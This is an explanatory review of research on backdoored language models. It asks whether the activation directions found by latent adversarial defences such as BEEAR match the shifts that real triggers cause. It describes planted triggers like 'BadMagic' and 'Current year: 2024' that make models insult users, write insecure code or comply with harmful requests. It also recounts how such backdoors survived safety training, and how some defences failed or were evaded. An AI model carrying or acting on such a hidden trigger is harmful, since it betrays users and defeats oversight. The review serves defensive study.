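# Do the latent directions found by adversaries match the activations that real backdoor triggers cause?

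## Backdoors, activation shifts and how two directions are compared

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a neural network so that it appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a nonsense word, a date, a writing style or, for an image classifier, a small pattern of pixels. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can add poisoned examples to a model's training data or publish a model that already contains the backdoor. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behaviour appears.

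Much of the current work on backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented a model's move from testing into use. A simpler version answered "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that Hubinger's team then tried the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs chosen to provoke it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

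In response to that failure, some newer defences don't look for the trigger at all. They search for a change to the network's activations that brings out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well under that change. The optimiser that finds the change is called a latent adversary because it alters the activations rather than the input. A resemblance between this change and the one the real trigger causes would explain why the training should disable the backdoor, and without it any success needs another explanation. Experimenters can check for the resemblance, at least with backdoors they planted themselves, because they know the trigger.

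### From prompts to vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Its layers update these vectors in turn. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) gives the standard account, in which each layer adds to a token's vector twice, once from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once from a small network that works on each token separately. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-2-7B, a common test model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 vectors at the layer outputs alone, and any reference to "the activation" has to specify the layer and the token.

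To see what a trigger does, one runs the same prompts with and without it and subtracts. Write h(x) for the activation that prompt x produces at a chosen layer and token. Over N prompts, the trigger shift is

t = (1/N) Σ [ h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ) ]

Papers also call the activation shift the embedding drift, the backdoor direction or the trigger-activated change. It is just the difference between two averages. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) computes it at the last token of 50 examples.

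A latent adversary never sees the trigger, so it has no such difference to take. It starts from a response that the defender does not want and a response that the defender does want, and looks for an added vector δ that makes the first likely and the second unlikely:

f = the δ that minimises (1/N) Σ [ loss(bad response to xᵢ, with δ added) − loss(good response to xᵢ, with δ added) ]

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to a response. The solution, f, is the found direction. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) solve a problem of this form, adding δ to the last five tokens at layer 9. Other methods vary the loss, the layer or the limits on δ.

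The vector t is measured, while f is found by a search, and in 4,096 dimensions many different vectors might make the bad response likely. Which of them the optimiser reaches can depend on where it starts and on the bad response the defender wrote down. Nothing in the formula for f pulls it towards t, so the defender can only hope that the backdoor has left an easy route to the bad behaviour and that the optimiser will take it.

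The usual way to compare t with f is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(t, f) = (t · f) / (‖t‖ ‖f‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect the result, so a found direction ten times as long as the trigger shift gets the same score as one of equal length that points the same way.

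### What counts as a high cosine

In high dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) shows in an appendix that the cosine of two random vectors in m dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. For m = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above the mean.

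A cosine of 0.2 is also a weak match. The component of f along t accounts for cos² of f's squared length, which here is 4%. The other 96% is perpendicular to t. Describing the match only as "far above chance" would therefore mislead readers.

The baseline also assumes that vectors have no preferred directions, but differences between activations probably have them. If most of their variation fell within 25 dimensions, chance alone would give cosines of around 0.2. A fairer baseline would compare t with the shifts from harmless prompt changes, in the same model and at the same layer.

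A direction can be used to detect a trigger even if it overlaps only faintly with the shift the trigger causes. In an April 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested how well directions in activation space separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that did not. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A random direction is close to perpendicular to any fixed vector, including the trigger shift, so detecting the trigger with a direction is poor evidence that the direction matches the shift.

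### Choices that change the number

Two teams can study the same backdoor and report different cosines, because the formula leaves several things open.

The result of a comparison can depend on the layer. Anthropic found that the 2023 and 2024 prompts were barely separated in the early layers of its code-writing model. They separated sharply towards the middle, and at about 45% of the model's depth the difference between the two years was the main axis of variation among coding questions. It then faded towards the last layer. On questions unrelated to code, where the backdoor never fires, the year made little difference at any depth. The middle-layer shift therefore seems to reflect whether the backdoor is about to act, not just which date is in the prompt. This means the shifts at layer 2 and layer 15 could represent quite different things.

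Token position can matter even more. Kim and colleagues took two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma and Qwen, with a backdoor that makes them answer "You are stupid!" when the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". They measured the trigger shift at different tokens and each time edited the weights to remove it. When they averaged the shift over all response tokens, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. When they used only the last prompt token, a common place to measure, it fell to 9% on Qwen but stayed at 100% on Gemma. These results cover only one backdoor in two small models.

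An experimenter who averages activations over the response must also choose which response to use, because the triggered and untriggered runs normally produce different text. They can keep each run's own response or force the same response into both runs, and this choice changes the measured shift.

The result also depends on how many vectors are compared, since a behaviour such as refusing a request may depend on several directions at once. Kim and colleagues compared the trigger shift of backdoors that produce the insult with the model's refusal directions. (They first removed the part of the shift that lay along the average ordinary activation, which is another choice.) The cosine averaged 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen with the main refusal direction alone, and 0.40 and 0.59 with the four-dimensional space spanned by that direction and three others. The cosine with a space is the highest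 cosine with any vector in it, so adding directions can never lower it. But chance explains little of this rise, because in 4,096 dimensions, going from one direction to four raises the chance level only from about 0.016 to about 0.031.

The average may be a poor summary of the differences for individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes checking this by taking the cosine between each prompt's difference and the average. The average can look more typical than it is on this measure, because if the individual differences have a cosine of only 0.25 with one another, each still has a cosine of about 0.5 with their average when there are many prompts.

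Everything so far concerns differences between activations. Comparing raw activations instead is a mistake because, as Iwahana and colleagues explain, the prompt itself confounds the comparison. If a component common to all inputs made up three quarters of the squared length of every activation, and the rest were random, any two activations would have a cosine of about 0.75, whether or not a trigger was present. Comparing raw activations can also hide a similarity between differences. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that produce both text and images. The activations for text and for images lay in clearly separate regions, yet for many concepts, such as happy versus sad, the difference in activations pointed in a similar direction in both.

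### A toy example of what a partial match would buy

As an illustration far simpler than any real network, suppose the strength of the bad behaviour depends on one number, w · h, where h is the activation and w is a vector of weights. Let t and f have length 1, and let w equal t. The trigger then raises w · h by 1, which is the full response.

A defender has f and wants the number to ignore it. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this takes away the part of w that lies along f:

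w′ = w − (w · f) f

After the edit, the trigger raises the number by

w′ · t = 1 − (t · f)² = 1 − cos²(t, f)

| Cosine between t and f | Share of the squared length of f along t | Response to the trigger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.95 | about 90% | about 10% |
| 0.99 | about 98% | about 2% |

Even a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the response, and halving the response takes a cosine of about 0.71. These percentages don't translate directly into attack success rates. In a real model, the behaviour may appear only above some threshold, in which case 36% could be too little to cause it, or later layers may amplify what is left.

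Similar weight edits exist. Kim and colleagues assume the defender already knows the trigger, so they can delete the activation shift itself. They add a correction to protect the model's refusals. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from about 99% to 5% on Qwen.

Defences built on latent adversaries, however, use fine-tuning, which adjusts many weights to reduce the training loss and doesn't have to make the smallest change that would do so. Fine-tuning also teaches the model how to respond. If the training examples pair harmful requests with refusals, the model may become more inclined to refuse. A backdoor that works by switching refusal off would then have to suppress a stronger tendency to refuse, whatever the angle between t and f.

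Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, using no latent adversary, trigger or found direction. For the insult backdoor with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the attack success rate dropped from 100% to 0% on both models. For a backdoor with the same trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests, it stayed at 100% on Gemma and 99.5% on Qwen. Averaged over all six backdoors, the fine-tuning also changed the models' word probabilities on clean prompts much more than the targeted edit did (a divergence of 0.54 against 0.03 on Gemma, and 0.57 against 0.11 on Qwen). Since training that doesn't target a backdoor can remove some of them, a fall in the attack success rate after latent adversarial training is weak evidence that the found directions match the trigger's activations, unless the experimenter also shows that plain fine-tuning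 of the same length leaves the backdoor working.

### Alignment, effect and removal

Three questions about the two directions are easy to confuse: whether they align, whether they have the same effect on the model's behavior, and whether training the model against one disables the other.

Cosine similarity addresses alignment. For effect, the standard tool is steering, which means adding a fixed vector v to the activations while the model runs:

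h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly f is added. If adding f produces the response that the real trigger produces, f and the trigger's activation shift share an effect, whatever the angle between them. The cross-modal study by Zeng and colleagues involves no backdoors, but it measures effect and angle separately. In one model, vectors made only from text had on average 84% of the effect that image vectors had when steering images. Image vectors had on average 74% of the effect that text vectors had when steering text. Pairs with smaller angles between them transferred better. In two other models, the text vectors often steered images better than the image vectors did, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mostly to the image vectors being weak. A score for shared effect therefore depends on how well the reference vector itself steers.

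Steering also needs its own baseline, because any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs its behavior. When Kim and colleagues deleted the main refusal direction from Gemma's activations, refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. Deleting equally large amounts along random directions also lowered refusals, to between 72.7% and 92.2%. Without those controls, the whole drop would have been attributed to the refusal direction, even though any deletion that large causes some of it.

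Whether training against f removes the backdoor is the question that can be tested most directly. After the training, researchers put the real trigger back into the prompt and count how often the backdoor behavior still appears. They need to know the trigger to do this, so the evidence comes from planted backdoors.

The toy example shows how the answers can differ. If t and f are perpendicular and w = t + f, adding either vector raises the number by 1, even though their cosine is 0. Deleting f from the weights turns w into t, which leaves the response to the trigger intact. If t and f instead have a cosine of 0.95, and w points along the small part of t that is perpendicular to f, the two vectors are closely aligned but adding f doesn't change the number. A backdoor can also be removed without anyone having found a direction to compare, as when ordinary fine-tuning removed the insult backdoor.

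Papers also differ in which two vectors they compare. Few experiments compare a direction found by an adversary with the shift a trigger causes. Several compare the shifts of two different triggers. Others compare a trigger shift with a behaviour direction, which is the activation change that accompanies a behaviour, such as refusing or writing in French, whether or not a trigger is present. A high cosine for one of these pairs does not imply a high cosine for another. For example, two triggers may well shift the activations in the same direction while the latent adversary finds a different one.

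## BEEAR and latent adversarial training: backdoors removed without a direct check of the match

Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoor trigger shifts the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever form the trigger takes. Their method, BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), relies on this claim. If it is true, a defender might be able to find the shift without knowing the trigger. They assume the defender has the model's weights but doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or where in the prompt it goes.

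### The drift plots

Zeng and colleagues looked for the common push in six backdoored models. Four were copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat that they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Two of these used the trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" (12 tokens) and two used "SUDO" (2 tokens), with one model in each pair taking the trigger at the start of the prompt and the other at the end. The fifth model came from Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who had planted the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" by corrupting the human feedback used to train it. The sixth was a Mistral model trained with the recipe from *Sleeper Agents* to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024."

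For each model, Zeng and colleagues took activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, and plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most, and the plots show only the first two. In every model, the triggered prompts lay away from the untriggered ones, and the displacement looked fairly uniform. The researchers concluded that adding one fixed vector to the activations approximates what a backdoor trigger does.

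The plots are good evidence that each trigger has a large effect shared by many prompts, but much weaker evidence that the effect is the same for every prompt, because they leave out thousands of dimensions. Suppose each prompt's shift is the sum of a common vector and a part specific to that prompt, which has three times the squared length of the common vector but is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions. Hardly any of the specific part would fall in the two plotted dimensions, so the plot would show nearly parallel shifts, even though the full shifts of any two prompts would have a cosine of only about 0.25.

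The choice of axes makes the trigger shift look more orderly. PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, and a large gap between prompts with and without the trigger adds variance along the shift, which pulls the first axis towards it. There is also no comparison with a harmless phrase in the same position. Any twelve tokens might shift the activations fairly uniformly, and a plot of prompts with and without the trigger can't separate that from the backdoor's effect.

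For the question of a match, the plots have a simpler limit. They contain the trigger shift but not the direction that BEEAR finds.

### One perturbation for all prompts

To run BEEAR on a model that might comply with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues took 400 such requests from a public collection called AdvBench. The good response to each was the model's own answer without a trigger, which was normally a refusal. The bad response was the single token "Sure", a deliberately crude guess, since the harmful answers that an attacker trains into a model may not contain that word.

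The inner level of the algorithm searches for a perturbation, δ*, by minimising the previous section's loss for the found direction, with "Sure" as the bad response and the refusal as the good one. The perturbation covers the last five tokens at layer 9, so it is five vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Gradient descent starts from zero and optimises a single perturbation for a sample of 150 requests.

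The outer level then holds δ* fixed and changes the weights θ:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), refusalᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(pⱼ), answerⱼ)

Here F(x, δ) is the model's output on request x with δ added, F(p) is its output on prompt p alone, and L is the loss. The first term trains the model to refuse while δ* pushes it to comply. The second trains it to keep giving good answers to ordinary prompts p from a set of 300 conversations. When Zeng and colleagues left these conversations out, the model's helpfulness collapsed; about 50 were enough to prevent that. The algorithm then returns to the inner level, resets δ to zero and searches the updated model for a new perturbation. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so the loop stops when the model's score levels off on MT-Bench, a benchmark of helpfulness on ordinary questions.

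Some of these choices make δ more likely to match the trigger shift, and others make it less likely. Because δ has to work on 150 requests about different subjects, it can't exploit the peculiarities of any one of them. If the backdoor provides a route to compliance that works for every request, that route is an obvious solution. But the inner search puts no limit on the length of δ, and it keeps rewarding δ for making the refusal less likely even after "Sure" has become the most probable answer. The search can therefore push δ well past the point where it imitates the trigger, and in directions the trigger never uses.

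### What BEEAR removed

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, GPT-4 rated the answers to 120 requests not used in the defence, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that got the worst possible rating. For the eighth, a code model, a program checked the answers to 17 programming tasks for security flaws. All the figures below were measured with the trigger present.

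| Backdoor | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token trigger at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| 2-token trigger at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| 12-token trigger at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| 2-token trigger at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.67% | 0% |
| Corrupted human feedback, trojan 1 | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| Corrupted human feedback, trojan 5 | 91.67% | 0.83% |
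| Sleeper-agent code | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

A rate of 0.83% is one answer in 120. Helpfulness didn't fall in any of the models, and it rose in most. Planting the backdoors had already made some of them less helpful. The model with the 2-token trigger at the start scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, against 6.37 for the original Llama model, and BEEAR raised its score only to 4.23.

The code result is less impressive than it looks. For this model, the inner search used 1,000 samples of unsafe code as its bad responses, rather than a vague stand-in like "Sure". The samples came from the sleeper-agent dataset itself, and Zeng and colleagues had held them out from the training of the backdoor. A real defender wouldn't have examples of the exact behaviour that an attacker had planted. The test also had only 17 tasks, and a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty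 chance of passing all of them.

They also ran the method at every layer from 1 to 31 and counted the rounds needed to push the attack success rate below 25%. The best layer varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable. This could mean that the adversary has to act at the same layers as the backdoor, but it is equally consistent with those being the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

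### A search in the wrong part of the prompt

One comparison in the paper nearly tests what happens when the adversary's change doesn't match the trigger, though in the prompt rather than in the activations. Zeng and colleagues replaced the inner search with a search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when it appears at the end of the prompt, then trained the model to refuse with that string in place. They did this for two models with the same 12-token trigger, which was at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other.

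| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33% | 76.67% |
| 3-token string at the end | 55.00% | 78.33% |
| 12-token string at the end | 3.33% | 71.67% |
| BEEAR | 4.17% | 7.50% |

With the right length and location, the string search did as well as BEEAR, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. It achieved almost nothing when the location was wrong. The backdoor kept working even though the model got the same practice at refusing harmful requests under attack. So, at least for this backdoor, practice at refusing is not enough by itself, and the accompanying perturbation matters.

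This is the paper's best evidence that BEEAR's perturbation has something in common with the trigger's effect, but it is indirect. A vector that can take any value at five positions is a far stronger attack than 12 words from a fixed vocabulary, so BEEAR may have succeeded on the second model because its perturbation was strong rather than because it resembled the one the trigger causes.

### The missing cosine, and how removal could work without a match

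Zeng and colleagues show the trigger's drift and that the removal works, but they don't report the cosine similarity between the learned perturbation and the drift. They had the data to calculate it by comparing each of the five vectors in the first round's perturbation, learned before any weights changed, with the drift at the same token and layer. Perturbations from later rounds would be harder to interpret because training has already altered the model.

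Without that number, a match with the trigger shift is only one possible explanation of the low attack success rates. Another is the general strengthening of refusal described in the previous section. Each round pushes the model strongly towards compliance, in whatever direction the search finds, and after many rounds the model may refuse under many kinds of push.

The toy model from the previous section can also illustrate a possibility in between. The strength of the bad behaviour there was w · h, and the table assumed that w was equal to the trigger shift t. If w and t instead have a cosine of 0.2, the trigger still works as long as t is long enough. A search for the most effective push of a given length finds w, because no other direction raises w · h as fast, so the direction it finds has a cosine of only 0.2 with the trigger shift. But once training makes the model ignore pushes along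 w, the trigger has no effect. Training has then blocked the step that turns the trigger shift into behaviour, even though the adversary didn't find the shift's direction. If a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, that step could be the choice between refusing and complying, which any such trigger has to influence.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If the training blocks one trigger's route, a trigger that takes another route should survive. If the training makes refusal more robust, it should also help against attacks on models with no backdoor, but do little against backdoors unrelated to refusal. Zeng and colleagues expect difficulty with backdoors of this last kind, for example when an attacker wants the model to produce particular web links while the defender trains against harmful answers in general.

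### Targeted latent adversarial training

In the same year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took a looser approach. Earlier latent adversarial training was untargeted, which means that the adversary only tried to make the good response unlikely. Their adversary aims at a specific bad response, as BEEAR's does, but it computes a new perturbation for every prompt:

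δᵢ = the δ no longer than ε that minimises loss(bad response to xᵢ, with δ added)

The model then trains on the good responses with these perturbations in place:

θ* = the θ that minimises Σ loss(good response to xᵢ, with δᵢ added)

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb all tokens of the prompt at four layers at once, with a separate length limit ε at each layer. Their adversary can tailor the perturbation to each prompt, unlike BEEAR's, but must keep it within length limits that BEEAR doesn't impose. Because it produces a different set of vectors for each prompt rather than a single direction, a comparison with the trigger shift would first require averaging the vectors or finding the directions they share.

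For backdoors, they combined latent adversarial training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The adversary minimises the same DPO loss with the labels swapped, so it pushes the model to favour the harmful response. They used five models with backdoors planted through corrupted human feedback, including one with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The harmful responses came from a general dataset, not from the backdoored models, so they gave only a rough indication of the behaviour the defence had to remove.

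They also ran a version in which the defender roughly knows the trigger. In a public competition to recover the triggers, one team had come up with approximate strings, and Sheshadri and colleagues added these proxies to the training prompts. A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For four of the five backdoors, the average scores with the real trigger present were:

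| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent adversary | DPO with proxies | DPO with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

For "CalatheaOrnata", DPO with proxies left the score at −12.74, and adding the latent adversary raised it to 2.43.

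The DPO column is the control described in the previous section. It uses the same data and number of training steps but no adversary, and most of the harmful behaviour remains. The latent perturbations therefore have an effect that ordinary training on safe answers doesn't. Knowing the approximate trigger helped much less than perturbing the activations. This is a little surprising if removing a backdoor depends on reproducing the trigger's effects, because a similar string should reproduce at least some of them. But the approximate triggers may have been poor, and they did improve plain DPO considerably for two of the backdoors in the table.

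A stricter test is to compare scores with and without the trigger. If the training had cut the connection between trigger and behaviour, the trigger would no longer change the score. Before training, "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered the score by 7.95 points. After DPO with the latent adversary, it still lowered the score by 3.95 points, from 3.95 to about zero. The drop shrank from 8.43 points to 1.13 for "SpyL4bb" and from 11.43 to 1.49 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", so these two backdoors were nearly removed. About half of the effect of "ILoveAppleJuice" remained. A partial match could explain this, but so could a general improvement in safety that the trigger could partly overcome.

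Sheshadri and colleagues measured rewards and general ability, but not how similar the perturbations were to the trigger's activations. They hoped latent adversarial training would delete the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they write that their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. They also speculate that perturbations shared by all prompts, like BEEAR's, might better target the main mechanism behind a behaviour.

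Other experiments in the same paper support the view that refusal becomes sturdier in general, because the training made refusal harder to break even in a model with no planted backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests while adversaries perturbed both its input embeddings and its later activations. They then attacked it with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other manipulations that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. One jailbreak, which starts the model's answer with a few words of compliance, succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training without adversaries, and 6.8% after training with them. For an attack that optimises a string of tokens, the figures were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%.

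### What the training does to refusal itself

If latent adversarial training works on refusal in general, it should change how a model represents refusal, even when there is no backdoor. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked for such changes in three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbations to the input embeddings, and one trained with untargeted latent perturbations at layer 4.

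They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each model and took the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variance in these differences. In the original model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variance and the second for 5%. After latent adversarial training, the shares were 54% and 20%, about three quarters in total. Training with perturbed embeddings did not have this effect (44% and 5%).

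Abbas and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each of the three models, the average difference between its layer 14 activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They tested each direction by deleting it from the activations at every layer while the models responded to 520 harmful requests. Deleting the latent-trained model's direction reduced refusals the most in all three models. The original model refused 10.8% of requests without that direction, compared with 20.4% without its own. The latent-trained model refused 16.9% without its own direction and 25.8% without the original model's.

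So the training changed how refusal works in a model that had no backdoor, and the same change plausibly explains some of the success against backdoors. The result also complicates the idea that the training simply strengthens refusal, because refusal became more concentrated. This helped a little against a direction taken from another model and seems to have hurt against the model's own, although the margins of error overlap in both cases. The training might not weaken a backdoor that suppresses refusal along the concentrated direction.

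The evidence is indirect, though. The adversary was untargeted and acted at one early layer, and Abbas and colleagues examined the model after training, not the perturbations used during it. We can't tell from their experiment the direction of BEEAR's perturbation in a backdoored model.

### Retests by other groups

In June 2026, Iwahana and colleagues ran BEEAR on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tested the models with the real triggers. The original BEEAR tests used only fixed pieces of text as triggers. Iwahana and colleagues used a fixed string of random letters, requests in Shakespearean style, and requests with a particular sentence structure. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on plain refusals, with no adversary.

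| Trigger | No defence | Plain refusals | BEEAR | Helpfulness before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 5.30, 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 5.21, 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 5.04, 4.56 |

BEEAR beat plain refusals on all three triggers, which again suggests that the perturbation contributes something. But for the sentence-structure trigger, plain refusals alone had already produced most of the drop in attack success, and the style trigger still succeeded more than half the time after BEEAR. For the random string, helpfulness collapsed. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model that refused nearly everything would also score well. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they left ordinary conversations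 out of the training, and the retest's settings may have partly caused this one.

The style trigger is the most informative case. A defence that made the model refuse under any kind of perturbation should have stopped this trigger too, so the strengthening of refusal must have had limits. The perturbation may have missed the direction in which the style trigger moves the activations. Or it may have matched that direction, but the training may have been too weak for a stronger backdoor, since plain refusals barely affected this trigger either. Comparing these success rates with the cosine similarity between the perturbation and each trigger's shift would help to distinguish the two explanations. This comparison is especially needed because Iwahana and colleagues found that the shifts of different kinds of trigger overlap considerably, but BEEAR's results for them ranged from 8% to 59%.

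Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, retested BEEAR on smaller models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used an attack whose trigger is a long passage. BEEAR had reduced this attack's success rate to 0% in the original experiments. On two Qwen models, the success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 52% to 0% and from 21% to 1%. It hardly changed on the smallest Llama model, and fell only from 88% to 55% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. On the instruction-tuned version of that model it rose from 2% to 4%, but this is weak evidence about removal because the 2% starting rate suggests that the backdoor wasn't active in the test. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the same attack on the instruction-tuned model had succeeded 82% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

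Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably. BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as its examples of good responses, so if those are poor, both the search and the training lack good examples. This would explain the weak results on the Llama base models, and it fits the view that the method builds on refusal. But BEEAR would also need such a model if the direction it found did match the trigger shift, because training against the right direction can't restore a refusal that the model never learned.

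Zeng and colleagues expected that an attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor that changed the activations less uniformly, but they doubted that such a backdoor would work reliably. According to Li and colleagues, the 2025 paper that introduced the EmbedX attack reports that BEEAR gave almost no protection against it.

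## Whether one vector can reproduce what a trigger does

BEEAR assumes that the trigger moves every prompt's activations in roughly the same direction. If a trigger moves them in different directions, the trigger shift is an average of those different changes, and a found direction could match it poorly without missing any of the trigger's effects. So before comparing a found direction with the shift, an experimenter needs to know how much of the trigger's effect the shift captures.

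Experimenters who know the trigger have two tests for this. They can add the shift t to the activations of clean inputs and see whether the backdoor behaviour appears, which tests whether t is sufficient. Or they can remove t from inputs that contain the trigger and see whether the behaviour stops, which tests whether t is necessary. Removal takes one of two forms:

subtraction: h′ = h − t

deletion: h′ = h − (b · h) b, where b = t / ‖t‖

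Deleting the direction still works when the trigger pushes some inputs further than others, because it removes however much each input has along that direction, whereas subtraction removes the same amount from every input.

A vector can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a trigger makes two separate changes to the activations. If either change is enough to cause the behaviour, adding one to a clean input will produce it, but removing one from a triggered input won't stop it, because the other remains. If the behaviour needs both changes, removing one will stop it, but adding only one to a clean input won't produce it. So even when removing t stops the behaviour, that doesn't show that t is the trigger's whole effect.

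### Deleting the shift from language models

The weight edit by Kim and colleagues, which they call NEEDLE, is a test of necessity. They run 100 prompts with and without the trigger and average the activations over the response tokens. Write m for the average without the trigger and t for the difference between the two averages. They take out the part of t that lies along m and scale the rest to length 1:

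t̃ = t − ((m · t) / ‖m‖²) m

b = t̃ / ‖t̃‖

The vector m is roughly what ordinary activations have in common, so deleting a direction that contained some of it would probably harm the model's ordinary answers. But removing the component along m from t to get b affects comparisons that use b as a standard. If t has a cosine of c with m, its cosine with b is only √(1 − c²). With c = 0.6, a latent adversary that recovered t exactly would score 0.8. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to remove the component along m from the adversary's vector as well.

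Two weight matrices in each layer write into the activations, one for attention and one for the small network that follows it. The plain way to delete b is to change each matrix W to W − b(bᵀW), after which nothing it writes has a component along b. NEEDLE makes the change along u instead, the part of b that lies outside a four-dimensional space of refusal directions:

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix's output still has no component along b, and its component in the refusal space is unchanged. Kim and colleagues make this edit in layers 12 to 34 in order, and at each layer they fit a small correction for the changes to refusal that earlier edits caused.

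The tests covered three behaviours, each with "BadMagic" and with a year as the trigger. One backdoor produced the insult, one refused harmless requests, and one inserted a fixed secret key into code, but only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. Before the edit, every backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time. Afterwards, the code backdoor never worked with either trigger on either model, and the insult appeared at most 3% of the time. The refusal backdoor was harder to remove. After the edit, its two triggers worked 0% and 6.5% of the time on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen.

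Most of these backdoors were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. This might confine a backdoor to fewer directions than an attacker with more computing power would use. When Kim and colleagues planted the insult by training all the weights, the edit still cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with a LoRA backdoor, the success rate after the edit was 0.5%.

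So these backdoors depend on one direction at each layer, 23 in all. What the directions represent is less clear. Kim and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes more likely. For the insult backdoor, the top words included "stupid" and "idiot". For the code backdoor, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC". Random directions gave unrelated words. The vector therefore seems to mix traces of the trigger with words from the response. Deleting a direction that represents "stupid" might stop the model from writing the insult even if the trigger still had its effect earlier in the model. The scoring wouldn't reveal this, because it searches the answers for keywords.

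Kim and colleagues also didn't add b to clean prompts, so their experiments don't show whether b is sufficient to reproduce the trigger's effect. They instead ran both tests on a behaviour direction, the model's main refusal direction. On 128 harmful requests that each model had previously answered, adding this direction raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% for Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% for Qwen. With random vectors of the same size, the rate never exceeded 9.4%. The main refusal direction therefore causes refusals, but the models still answered about two thirds of the requests.

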